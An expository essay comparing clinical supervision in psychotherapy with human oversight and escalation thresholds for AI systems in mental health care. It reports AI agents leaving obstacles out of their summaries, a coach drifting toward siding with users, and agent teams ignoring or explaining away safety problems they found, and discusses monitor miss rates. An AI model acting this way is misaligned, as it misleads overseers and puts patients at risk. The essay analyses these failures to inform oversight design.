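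*Supervisor Self-Disclosure, the Supervisory Alliance, and Trainee Willingness to Disclose* (Mehr and Daltry, 2021) found that, among 143 psychology interns, those who reported a good working relationship with their supervisor were more willing to disclose. How much the supervisor disclosed made no measurable difference, although many supervisors believe that talking about their own failures encourages trainees to do the same. *Factors Influencing Trainee Willingness to Disclose in Supervision* (Mehr, Ladany and Caskie) had earlier found the same link between the working relationship and willingness to disclose among 201 doctoral students, but no separate effect of the student's anxiety.

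A 2019 study by Gibson and colleagues, which Mehr and Daltry cite, suggests that improving the supervisory relationship would do little for patients by itself. The quality of the relationship accounted for 24% of the variation in how much supervisees withheld about supervision, but only 3% for clinical work. A trainee who likes her supervisor may tell him that his advice is confusing and still not tell him that she skipped a risk assessment. To find that out, he probably has to ask about it specifically or look at the work himself.

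### Whether supervision improves outcomes

Supervisors who see only part of the work might still help patients. Schreyer and colleagues found 32 studies that measured supervisees or their patients before and after a period of supervision. The studies covered 1,614 supervisees and 2,282 patients, and the team could pool the results of 13 controlled studies. They expressed each effect as the difference between groups in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). For symptoms, a negative number means that the patients of therapists in the supervision group had fewer. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

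| Outcome | All comparisons | Against no supervision | Against another form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
| Relationship with patient | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |
| Patient's symptoms | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | −0.28 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |

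The best estimate is that supervision has a small benefit for symptoms, larger than the 0.15 that De Jong and colleagues found for progress feedback but much less certain. The data are compatible with no benefit and with one twice as large as the estimate. For competence and the therapeutic relationship, supervision did much better than no supervision, but one form of supervision did no better than another. The comparisons between forms often tested technique, such as live prompts against later video feedback, and both groups of therapists had a supervisor. Including these comparisons pulls the overall figures towards zero, so the comparisons with no supervision are a better guide to whether supervision works. There are only three of those for competence and four for the relationship.

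The quality of the studies is a bigger problem. Schreyer and colleagues rated three of the 16 randomised trials as having a low risk of bias, 11 as raising some concerns and two as high risk. They rated all 16 non-randomised studies as having a serious or critical risk. Many researchers had not published a plan in advance, which makes it easier to report only favourable results. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence "very low" for all three outcomes.

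The strongest result for patients comes from a 2006 trial by Bambling and colleagues, who gave therapists treating major depression one of two kinds of supervision or none. Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor (2017), in *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care*, calculate that patients in the two supervised groups ended with depression scores 0.50 and 0.76 standard deviations better than those in the unsupervised group. The trial had only 103 patients, and both estimates have wide margins of error. In a second study, of 93 people with psychotic symptoms, supervision was also associated with milder symptoms. A trial in substance abuse treatment found no effect on abstinence, but its comparison group had ordinary supervision rather than none.

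Snowdon and colleagues reviewed supervision across the health professions and found a clearer effect on what staff do than on what happens to patients. Supervision improved the process of care, such as following guidelines or performing resuscitation correctly, in 12 of 14 studies. It improved patients' health in three of six, and patients' experience of care in none of three. In psychotherapy, too, better technique may not bring better results. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues in which therapists' competence was unrelated to patients' outcomes.

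Some studies may also have underestimated the benefit of supervision. In a trial by Andersson and colleagues, therapists took a randomly chosen set of their cases to supervision, and those cases did no better than the others. Schreyer and colleagues repeat the researchers' explanation that therapists may have applied what they learned to all their patients. Comparing cases from the same therapist would miss that benefit.

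The evidence supports modest confidence that supervision makes therapists more skilled, and less confidence that it helps patients. It doesn't justify choosing one model of supervision over another. It also can't show whether supervisors catch the occasional patient who needs a different clinician, because an average symptom score would hardly change if a supervisor helped one patient in several hundred this way. Catching such patients is the most important function of supervision for escalation, and the support for it comes mainly from professional judgement.

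### Reviewing every reply or only some of them

A developer that supervises an AI system can keep a full record of every conversation, and can read it whether or not the system is willing to report a problem. But the records contain far more than anyone could read attentively.

One response is to have a person approve every output, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop". Experts in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* disagree about how much human involvement mental health care needs. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team monitored patients' conversations in its trial of the chatbot Therabot, wants a human in the loop for now because he thinks no generative system is ready to work alone. Arthur Kleinman would always require one. Hank Greely would drop the requirement wherever developers can prove that care is at least as good without it. Robert Levenson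 thinks people put too much faith in human checkers, who get tired and lose concentration.

Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, go further and argue that reviewing everything may make a service less safe. They cite vigilance research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay alert for rare events for more than 30 minutes. If a clinician checks 300 replies a day and one in 10,000 contains a serious error, she will see one about every 33 working days, after approving thousands of harmless replies. If the developer makes the system ten times safer, the gap between errors grows to well over a year, and she is probably less likely to notice one when it appears.

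The argument is plausible, but Scult and colleagues cite no test of clinicians reading chatbot conversations, and these may hold attention better than a laboratory task. Having people read every conversation would also cost less than it might seem. Their service handled 352,649 conversations in ten months, or about 1,160 a day. If each took five minutes to read, about a dozen people working eight-hour days could read them all afterwards. Approving each reply before the user sees it would be much harder, because someone who writes at three in the morning would have to wait for a clinician.

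Scult and colleagues prefer an arrangement they call "human on the loop", in which software examines every conversation and people examine the ones it selects, along with a random sample. Their service is an AI coach that patients of Grow Therapy can use between sessions. Grow Therapy is an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 clinicians. Scult and colleagues divide oversight of the coach into three layers.

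The first is design. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which have it help people practise skills and reflect, but not diagnose, advise on medication or handle a crisis. It refers users to their treating therapist for those. Before each new version goes live, the company tests it in many-turn conversations with simulated clients. In one test, the client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed drug. Other tests check that the system doesn't raise the alarm over low-risk conversations. A separate model scores the results, and people check a sample of its scores.

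The second layer works during the conversation. While one model writes the coach's reply, another checks the user's message for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If it rates the risk as low, the system asks whether the user is safe and offers resources. If it rates the risk as high, the system pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the treating therapist, who decides when the user may start again. The therapist can also read clients' conversations and switch the coach off. This is much closer to clinical supervision than what most chatbots offer, because the alert goes to someone who knows the patient and is already responsible for the treatment.

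In the third layer, another model scores every conversation after it ends, and clinicians use the scores to decide what to read. They prioritize safety alerts and read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Their findings are used to revise the instructions and alert thresholds.

Clinicians confirmed problems in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. Reading flagged conversations therefore finds many more problems in the same time, but the flags may still miss most problems. At that ratio, software that flags 5% of conversations catches only about 17% of those with problems. Even if it flags 20%, it misses half. Scult and colleagues do not report what share of conversations their software flags, so readers cannot tell how many problems it misses.

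The random sample shows some of what the flags miss, but it can easily miss rare failures. If clinicians read 1,000 unflagged conversations and find no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, which would be about a thousand failures over 350,000 conversations. To detect serious harm, a service has to rely much more on live alerts, tests with simulated clients, and complaints from users and therapists.

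Human review found faults that the software had not corrected. Clinicians noticed that the system was interrupting people who described panic-like symptoms and sending them to crisis resources they did not need. Scult and colleagues report fewer needless interruptions after the company adjusted the thresholds, and no loss in detecting real danger, but they give no figures for either.

Reviewers also saw the coach siding with users in their quarrels with other people. The company traced this partly to the coach's memory of earlier conversation, which made it increasingly adopt the user's view. After the company shortened that memory, the coach did better on this measure. But a system that remembers less may be worse at noticing that someone has been declining for weeks, so a company that shortens memory needs another way to follow the user over time.

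The paper describes a product in which all five authors have a stake. Three work for Grow Therapy, one advises it, and the fifth is collaborating with it on research. They did not compare their arrangement with full review or any other arrangement. They report that 61.9% of conversations ended with the user sounding more positive or hopeful, but software made that judgement, and a hopeful last message is not evidence that a patient improved. The paper shows that a company can run such a system on a large scale, but not whether it is safer than the system it is meant to replace.

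The same kind of sorting could help with the human therapist's 20 hours of recordings. Levenson suggests having software review therapy sessions for signs of risk, since supervisors rarely check therapists' work once training ends. In *Pedagogical AI in Mental Health*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a small model that rates how urgently a supervisor should review a session. It identified risk correctly in only 63.6% of 22 test sessions, which were screening interviews conducted by a virtual agent, not therapy. That is not yet enough evidence for supervisors to rely on such a tool when choosing which recordings to skip.

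### When an AI system leaves out the obstacle

Some AI systems work unobserved and then report on what they did, as a supervisee does. A coding agent may spend hours on a task and give its user a short summary. If a file it needs is missing, the agent may work around the problem without mentioning it in the summary.

For the person in charge, this is much like a trainee not mentioning that she skipped a risk assessment. The report looks complete, so he has no reason to ask or step in. The omission can do more damage than the obstacle, because he could have supplied the missing file in a minute if he had known.

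Supervisees and AI systems may leave things out for quite different reasons. Supervisees in the surveys knew what they were withholding, and many said they feared being judged. An AI system might omit an obstacle without intending to hide it, perhaps because training rewarded reports that sound finished, as it can reward guessing. What they omit may differ too, since supervisees are most reluctant to criticise the supervisor, while an AI system might leave out a plain fact about the task, such as a missing file.

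An AI system's omissions are also easier to measure than a supervisee's. A tester can remove a file and check whether the system's report mentions that it is missing. Surveys of supervisees depend on people admitting what they hid, and people can't report omissions they never noticed. The developer can also change the AI system's instructions and rerun the same test to see whether the change helped.

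The biggest difference is that an agent's actions leave a record that does not depend on its own report. If it tried to open a file and failed, the log contains the error. A developer can have separate software compare the log with the report and send any mismatch to a person. That works less well for a system that talks with people about their lives, because the log contains only what the user typed, and users can leave things out just as patients can. A reviewer who looks only at jobs where the agent reported trouble will miss the problems it didn't report, so some checks should cover jobs it reported as finished without a problem.

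## Asking for advice while keeping the case

Reviewing finished work reveals problems only after they have happened. In consultation, the therapist raises the problem herself while there is still time to act, and a colleague spends minutes on the case instead of months. But the colleague usually knows only what she tells him, so the value of his advice depends a good deal on how she asks.

### What to ask, and what comes back

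In the fictional case, the trainee phoned an eating disorder specialist. If she had written to him, her request might have read: "A 20-year-old student in treatment for anxiety says she has made herself vomit after dinner most days since the spring. She also skips lunch. She has never fainted. I have asked how often it happens but have not tried to treat it. I plan to book a medical check and continue treating her anxiety. How soon should a physician see her, and could the anxiety treatment do harm in the meantime?"

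The note gives the relevant facts, what the trainee has tried, what she proposes to do next, and a question. The proposal is easy to leave out, but it saves the specialist from having to devise a plan from scratch, and it can reveal a mistake the trainee didn't know to ask about. If she had written that she planned to book the medical check for next month, the specialist would have corrected her even if she hadn't asked about timing.

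Real requests are often worse. *Adoption and impact of an eConsult system in a fee-for-service setting* reports that referrals from primary care often lack a question and relevant clinical data, and that in some studies specialists had received no information before the visit in up to 68% of cases. A consultant who will never meet the patient can't fill these gaps by asking her, as a specialist can during a visit.

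The Champlain BASE service in eastern Ontario has made this exchange routine. A family doctor or nurse practitioner fills in an online form with the patient's history and a question, and can attach test results or images. The specialist has a week to give advice, ask for more information, or recommend seeing the patient in person. They can go back and forth until the person who asked closes the case. *Evaluation of an electronic consultation service in psychiatry for primary care providers* (Archibald, Stratton and colleagues, 2018) covers all 169 of the service's psychiatric cases from 2011 to early 2015. Three quarters needed only one question and one answer, and 88% took the psychiatrist less than 15 minutes. Replies typically came within two or three days, when Canadians were waiting 20.8 weeks on average for psychiatric care.

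In 62% of these cases, the person asking got advice on a new or additional course of action. In another third, the psychiatrist confirmed a plan that person already had. Three quarters of the questions were about drugs, which suit a short written answer. Only one user said the consultation was of minimal value to the patient, and that patient needed emergency help. A service that takes days to reply needs a separate route for emergencies, and so does an AI system that sends its questions to a human's inbox.

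### Teams, case reviews and written questions

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment for people with borderline personality disorder, many of whom harm themselves, requires every therapist to belong to a consultation team and attend its weekly meetings. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* explains that patients often reward therapists for ineffective behaviour and punish them for effective behaviour. For example, a patient may become very friendly when the therapist lets him avoid talking about a recent self-injury. The therapist is unlikely to ask for advice about this, because the sessions seem to her to be going better. The AI coach in the service Scult and colleagues describe drifted in a similar way, increasingly siding with its users. A fixed weekly meeting gives colleagues a chance to notice the drift even if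 the therapist hasn't.

The evidence for the team itself is thin. *Effectiveness of dialectic behavioral therapy in routine outpatient care*, a Berlin study, found that significantly fewer patients dropped out when their therapists attended the team meetings. But therapists who attend meetings may also be more conscientious in other ways. Many of the trials that support DBT included a team, so the team may account for part of the treatment's success, as *The DBT implementation journey of dialectical behaviour therapy in five European countries* suggests. However, trials of the whole treatment can't show how much the team contributes.

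Collaborative care, which treats depression and other common disorders in primary care, has far more evidence behind it. A care manager stays in regular contact with patients and links the family doctor with a mental health specialist, usually a psychiatrist. Patients fill in symptom questionnaires, and the care manager tracks their scores in a registry. The psychiatrist reviews the caseload with the care manager and suggests changes for patients who are not improving, mostly without meeting them. The family doctor still prescribes and remains responsible. *Applying the Principles for Digital Development* points out that the care manager reaches out to every patient in the group, including those who don't come to appointments. A patient's scores can therefore bring him to the psychiatrist's attention even if his doctor isn't worried.

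*Impact of telephone delivered case-management on the effectiveness of collaborative care*, a meta-analysis of 103 comparisons, found that collaborative care improved depressive symptoms by 0.30 standard deviations more than usual care (95% CI 0.25 to 0.36). That is twice the effect De Jong and colleagues found for progress feedback, and much more certain than any estimate for supervision. But patients in collaborative care also got more contact and were 48% more likely to take antidepressants, so the psychiatrist's advice can't explain the whole difference.

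Schillok, Gensichen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Components of Collaborative Care for Depression in Primary Care*, analysed the records of 20,046 patients from 35 trials to compare the effects of each component. The treatment itself contributed most, particularly manual-based psychotherapy and family involvement. Every other component also helped, but less. An older meta-analysis by Gilbody and colleagues, summarised in *Effectiveness of service linkages in primary mental health care*, found better results where a specialist supervised the care manager at regular, planned times. Both findings rest on comparisons between trials that differed in many other ways.

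The most useful trial for escalation compared collaborative care with referral. John Fortney and colleagues ran it in 24 clinics in rural Arkansas, Michigan and Washington that had no psychiatrist or psychologist on site (Psychiatric News, 2021). The patients had post-traumatic stress disorder or bipolar disorder, which family doctors often prefer to refer to specialists. Some received collaborative care with specialists who joined by video, while others were referred to specialists who treated them by video. The two groups did about equally well, and collaborative care took less of the specialists' time, according to HMP Global Learning Network. So a doctor doesn't always have to give up a case that is beyond her own competence, provided that someone follows the patient closely and a specialist regularly reviews the results.

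Written consultation may also reduce referrals, according to doctors who use it. In the cases Archibald and colleagues studied, users said the advice had avoided a referral they were considering in 31% of cases, while they still needed to refer in 28%. *The Utilization of Electronic Consultations (eConsults) to Address Emerging Questions*, an Ontario study of long COVID, found that 38% of cases avoided a referral. *Improving the Referral Process, Timeliness, Effectiveness, and Equity of Access*, which covers a Quebec pilot with 986 cases, found 40% overall and 50% in psychiatry. Medical Xpress' *Electronic consultations improve primary care physicians' access to subspecialty advice* (2022) reports 51% for the first two years of Ontario's province-wide service.

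Electronic consultation has hardly reduced total referrals. Liddy, Moroz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the impact of a multispecialty electronic consultation service*, randomly gave 57 Ontario family doctors access to the service and made 56 others wait. Referrals fell by 20% among doctors with access and by 15% among those without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. Peeters, Muris and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a Multi-specialty E-consultation Service on Hospital Referrals*, compared a Dutch region that adopted e-consultation early with the rest of the country and found no clinically meaningful reduction in referrals.

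Low use explains much of this. In the Dutch region, doctors sent neurologists about three written questions for every 100 referrals. Even if 40% of those questions avoided a referral, the total would fall by only about 1%, too little for a study of this size to detect. Internal medicine had about 22 questions per 100 referrals, enough for a visible effect. Referrals there did start to decline, but not significantly more than in the national sample. The doctors' own reports may also overstate the effect, because they depend on what a doctor thinks she would have done without the advice. *Family physician to hospital specialist electronic consultation*, a systematic review of 72 mostly observational studies, graded the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

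### How much a trainee may do before asking

A therapist who asks for advice only when she feels unsure won't ask about the cases she is wrongly sure about. To address this, medical training uses the trainee's level, rather than her confidence, to decide when she must ask. Educators commonly use a five-level scale and apply it to each activity separately.

| Level | What the trainee may do | When she must ask first |
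|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | She does not act |
| 2 | Act with the supervisor present | Always |
| 3 | Act alone, with the supervisor close at hand | On matters agreed beforehand; the supervisor checks the rest later |
| 4 | Act without supervision | When she judges that she needs to |
| 5 | Supervise others | When she judges that she needs to |

The student's therapist might be at level 3 for anxiety and level 1 for eating disorders. Before moving her up, supervisors watch her work, question her about her cases, read her notes, and ask colleagues and patients about her. They also consider whether she admits mistakes and seeks help when she should. A skilled trainee who never asks for help is hard to promote, because trainees at the higher levels have to recognise the exceptions themselves.

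Hospitals and clinics turn these levels into rules. Some require a senior physician to co-sign the prescriptions, tests or specialist referrals that junior doctors and nurse practitioners propose. At a Boston clinic where Google tested a diagnostic AI system, doctors in training had to finalize the plan with a senior physician, while nurse practitioners worked without direct oversight.

A developer could grade an AI system in the same way. It might let the system teach a breathing exercise unaided but require a clinician's approval, however confident the system is, before it says anything about changing a dose. Promotion is harder, because a trainee who has earned a level remains the same person, whereas a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight. The new model should have to qualify for its level again, at least for activities in which a mistake could do serious harm.

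### How physicians supervised AMIE

The system in the Boston clinic was AMIE, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, which questions patients by text and suggests diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, March 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. After taking the history, AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor was to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit.

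Seven physicians took turns watching every conversation live on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. They were to interrupt if someone was in immediate danger, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards they talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

They never stopped a conversation, but three times they made a remark to the patient, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that the date of a past operation was still in the future. AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases the researchers could follow up, and its first choice was right in 56%. Independent physicians judged its diagnoses and plans about as good overall as those of the patients' own doctors, though the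 doctors' plans were more practical and cost less.

Zero stops in 100 conversations is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about three in 100. The patients were also a fairly low-risk group, since clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded mental health complaints and pregnancy. Even so, one patient's real concern turned out to be a mental health problem missing from the appointment record, and another's involved pregnancy. Both left the study, although their cases resemble that of the student whose eating disorder came up in treatment for anxiety.

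The arrangement corresponds to level 2, and it took a physician's time for every chat. The next human check was weaker: in 16 of the 60 surveys returned by the patients' doctors, the doctor had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Halfway through, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one because of delays, expecting little loss of quality. Supervision continued, so the change posed little risk, but it shows how easily a system can change after people have begun to trust it.

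An earlier version of AMIE worked more like a junior doctor who writes up a case for approval. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), the system took the patient's history without giving individual medical advice. One AI agent conducted the interview while another checked each reply for advice and rewrote it if necessary. The system then drafted a message to the patient and a note containing the patient's account, the measurable findings, its assessment and a plan. An experienced physician could edit the note and send the message, or follow up with the patient directly. The physician did this later, so did not have to be present for the interview.

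The researchers tested this version with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. It avoided giving advice in 90% of them, about as often as nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same rule (92%) and more often than early-career doctors (72%). Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than physicians in a previous study spent conducting a text consultation.

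The reviews were less impressive. Physicians approved the message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios, but independent evaluators rated the decision favourably in only half. The edits made the diagnoses worse in 22% of scenarios and improved them in about 7%. The system also asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners wanted covered. Both groups of clinicians covered fewer, but a reviewer who sees only the finished interview can easily overlook a missing question.

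Part of the trouble may be that the note contains facts and a proposal but has no place for a question. The physician has to check all of it with equal care because nothing in it marks the weakest part. A system could add a line stating what it is least sure of and what would change its plan. Researchers would have to test whether that helps, because a physician who reads only the flagged point might miss an error elsewhere.

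### Who is consulting whom

In most of these designs, the AI system talks to the patient and a human advises or approves. The roles can also be reversed. The University of Utah's *How far can automation and AI support psychotherapy?* describes a framework in which Zac Imel, Vivek Srikumar, Brent Kious and colleagues sort automation in therapy into four categories:

- **A:** A chatbot follows a decision tree and delivers content that people wrote in advance.
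- **B:** An AI system reviews therapists' sessions and gives feedback or ratings.
- **C:** An AI system suggests interventions or wording, and a human therapist delivers the care.
- **D:** An AI system talks to patients and generates its own replies, possibly under supervision.

In B and C the therapist keeps the case and the AI system is her reviewer or consultant, so its mistakes normally pass through her before they reach a patient. In A, the script's writers decide in advance when the chatbot should bring in a human, and it can't respond to a danger they didn't foresee. D is the only kind in which the system itself needs someone to ask. Srikumar questions why anyone would start with the riskiest kind when lighter ones, such as note-taking, can already help. Imel co-founded Lyssn, which sells tools for assessing the quality of care, so he has a commercial interest in some of the lighter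 kinds.

The framework is useful because users and even health systems often don't know which kind of technology they have. But category D is too broad to settle questions about escalation. It includes both a coach that alerts the patient's therapist and a chatbot with no human involved. For someone in danger, that difference matters more than whether a script or a model wrote the words.

### Another AI as the consultant

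Human consultants are scarce, slow and not always available. A second AI system could answer in seconds at any hour, and developers already have AI agents review one another's work. For example, AMIE's advice checker has a narrow task and can change a reply before the patient sees it.

A more general kind of mutual review did poorly in a study of AI teams. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much to prioritize safety over cost. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

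The teams made less safe choices than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two less capable models.

The researchers then tried several remedies. They had coders review one another's work, gave each coder a dedicated reviewer, and had the manager review everything. They repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. None of these reliably closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with some models. A rule that coders must take any safety concern to the manager, much like a duty to consult, didn't close it either.

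Transcripts suggest that the single agent did better because it was more likely to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed patients. When agents in teams did discover the problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. A duty to report concerns therefore achieves little if nobody checks the part of the work where the concern would arise.

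Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change anyone's files. This closed the gap for some models, but results were uneven for others. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The same combination did best when teams built a news recommender, although with Opus 4.6 the team still scored eight points below the single agent. When teams wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team had a similar effect for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap.

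All five models were Anthropic's, and two of the four researchers work there. The researchers also judged the results against what a single agent would do, which is not necessarily the right choice. Still, the result fits clinical consultation. In a DBT team, a therapist can get advice from several colleagues and still be clearly responsible for the patient, as the family doctor is in collaborative care. The coders had reviewers, but until the researchers appointed a lead, no coder was responsible for the patients the finished program would miss.

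An AI consultant is therefore most promising where it has a defined question to answer and the system asking is clearly in charge of the whole task. It can catch a wrong dose or a forgotten question about fainting. But where a clinic's rules would require a trainee to ask a senior colleague first, the system should still get a human's approval, even if another AI has given a second opinion.

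## When to escalate, and what over-referral costs

The trainee in the fictional case had let the skipped lunch pass, a weak sign of an eating disorder, but rang her supervisor about the regular vomiting, a strong one. Her threshold for escalating a case was somewhere between the two. An AI system also needs a threshold, and its developer has to set it in advance. Setting it too low leads to over-referral, the escalation of cases that don't need it, and setting it too high leads to missed cases.

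### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that a case needs a human, *M* the cost of missing such a case, and *F* the cost of a needless referral. A system that keeps the case has an expected loss of *pM*. A system that escalates has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F*, because the referral turns out to be needless with probability 1 − *p*. Escalating is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

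*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a case is 50 times as bad as referring someone needlessly, the system should refer whenever the chance that the case needs a human is above 1/51, or about 2%. It should then refer even when it is 97% sure that the case does not need a human. If a miss is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Someone has to decide how many needless referrals they would accept to avoid one miss, but they don't have to put a separate value on either mistake.

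*M* is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm a human would have prevented. If the person would have come to the same harm with a human's help, *M* is zero.

The rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which concerned pattern-recognition systems that can decline to classify an item. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates it with a cost of 1 for an error and *c* for a rejection. If *c* is 0.2, the system labels an item positive when the probability that it is positive is above 80%, labels it negative when that probability is below 20%, and declines to classify it in between. The system doesn't need exact probabilities, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

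When an error is 50 times as bad as a rejection, *c* is 2%, almost the same as 1/51. The small difference arises because Chow penalizes every rejection, including the justified ones. The upper cut-off does not carry over to escalation. A machine can simply label an item it rates as 99% likely to be positive, but a chatbot that rates someone as 99% likely to be in danger has even more reason to bring in a human.

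*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only when the probabilities are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. Small errors matter a great deal at a threshold of 2%. If a system estimates a 1% probability that cases in a group need a human, when 3% of them do, it will escalate none of them. A developer who finds such a group could lower the threshold for that group alone.

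The costs are usually uncertain as well. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that limit how many items of each class the system may reject, so nobody has to state the costs. A developer could likewise limit interruptions to 2% of users who are in no danger, then try to find as many users in danger as possible. This avoids an argument about *M* and *F*, though any limit still implies a ratio between them.

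### When the human is wrong, tired or busy

Human reviewers make mistakes, though the discussion so far has assumed they are always right. In the test of AMIE with actors, physicians' edits made the diagnoses worse more often than better. If the human can be wrong, the system should escalate when its own expected loss is greater than the human's expected loss plus the cost of the referral.

Suppose again that a referral carries a loss of *F* and an error a loss of 50*F*. The AI system would be wrong in 6% of cases like this one, and a clinician in 4%. The expected loss is 3*F* if the system handles the case, and also 3*F* if it escalates, 2*F* from the clinician's errors and *F* from the referral. Escalation therefore gains nothing, even though 6% is three times the simple threshold. It would help only if the system's error rate exceeded the clinician's by more than two percentage points.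 A system can be quite unsure of a case and still have no reason to refer it if the available human would be nearly as unsure.

The clinician's error rate also changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy depends on how much work they have already done, and lets the developer set minimum and maximum workloads. If the clinician's error rate rises from 4% early in a shift to 5% late in it, a case where the system has a 6.5% chance of error is worth escalating early but not late.

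*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) reports that most research on deferral, in which a model passes a case to a human instead of answering, considers one model and one human, and that only recent work accounts for workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue of cases awaiting expert review. Each deferral carries one penalty for the review and another for the delay to later cases. The system defers when the expected loss from its own error exceeds the sum of the two, so its threshold rises as the queue grows. If the experts finish a case in half of all rounds, a case that joins an empty queue waits two rounds on average, and one that joins nine others waits 20.

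In simulations with medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts could finish each case before the next arrived. When the experts worked more slowly, a system that ignored the queue did much worse. The simulations show how congestion matters, but they don't measure how large its effect would be in a clinic, because Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right and that the developer knows every cost.

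If the threshold for escalation rises as the queue grows, a system might call a clinician for someone in danger at nine in the morning but not at nine in the evening, because more people are waiting. That is disturbing, and although it may be the best use of a fixed number of clinicians, it also means the service has too few. A service can keep some clinicians free for emergencies and treat a rising threshold as a reason to hire more.

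### A million conversations

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, 1,500 of them with people at real risk of suicide. That proportion comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. The proportion of conversations is probably lower, because OpenAI counted users, and someone at risk may also have many conversations about other things. The table shows the results when software checks all million conversations at two different settings.

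| | Sensitive setting | Specific setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| People at risk found | 1,380 | 1,320 |
| People at risk missed | 120 | 180 |
| False alarms | 149,775 | 19,970 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 6.2% |

A specificity of 0.85 still produces false alarms in 15% of 998,500 conversations, far more than the number of true alarms. With the threshold at 2%, only an alarm from the specific setting justifies an escalation. If each missed person counts as a loss of 50*F*, a service that escalates every alarm from the sensitive setting has a total loss of 155,775*F*, compared with 75,000*F* if it never escalates anyone and 28,970*F* if it uses the specific setting.

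*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy figures, which come from tests of one safety system on two sets of material. Neither set resembles ordinary traffic. The figures for the sensitive setting come from 400 simulated conversations, of which 264 were unsafe, and 92% of the alarms were true. At the same accuracy, less than 1% of the alarms in the example are true, only because danger is much rarer there.

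In ordinary use, the false alarm rate could be well below 2%. The safe conversations in that test grew out of posts about mental health, whereas many people ask a chatbot about recipes or spreadsheets, which software can easily recognise as harmless. Sensitivity could also be lower, because real people may be vaguer than simulated ones. For half the alarms to be true at a sensitivity of 0.88, specificity would have to reach about 99.87%.

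Even deciding who is "at real risk" takes judgement. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The company also says it has to tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

At the largest scale, even the high-specificity setting would overwhelm any staff. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the 0.15% to ChatGPT's 900 million users and gets more than 1.35 million people a week. Software that checked each user once a week with a specificity of 0.98 would raise about 18 million false alarms a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 37,000 full-time staff. A company of that size has to improve its specificity or settle for responses that need no human.

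### What needless escalation costs

The same arithmetic applied when health services tried to predict suicide from patients' records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 cohort studies of 64 models, with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 80%, but in most of them, a person classed as high-risk had a 1% or lower chance of dying by suicide.

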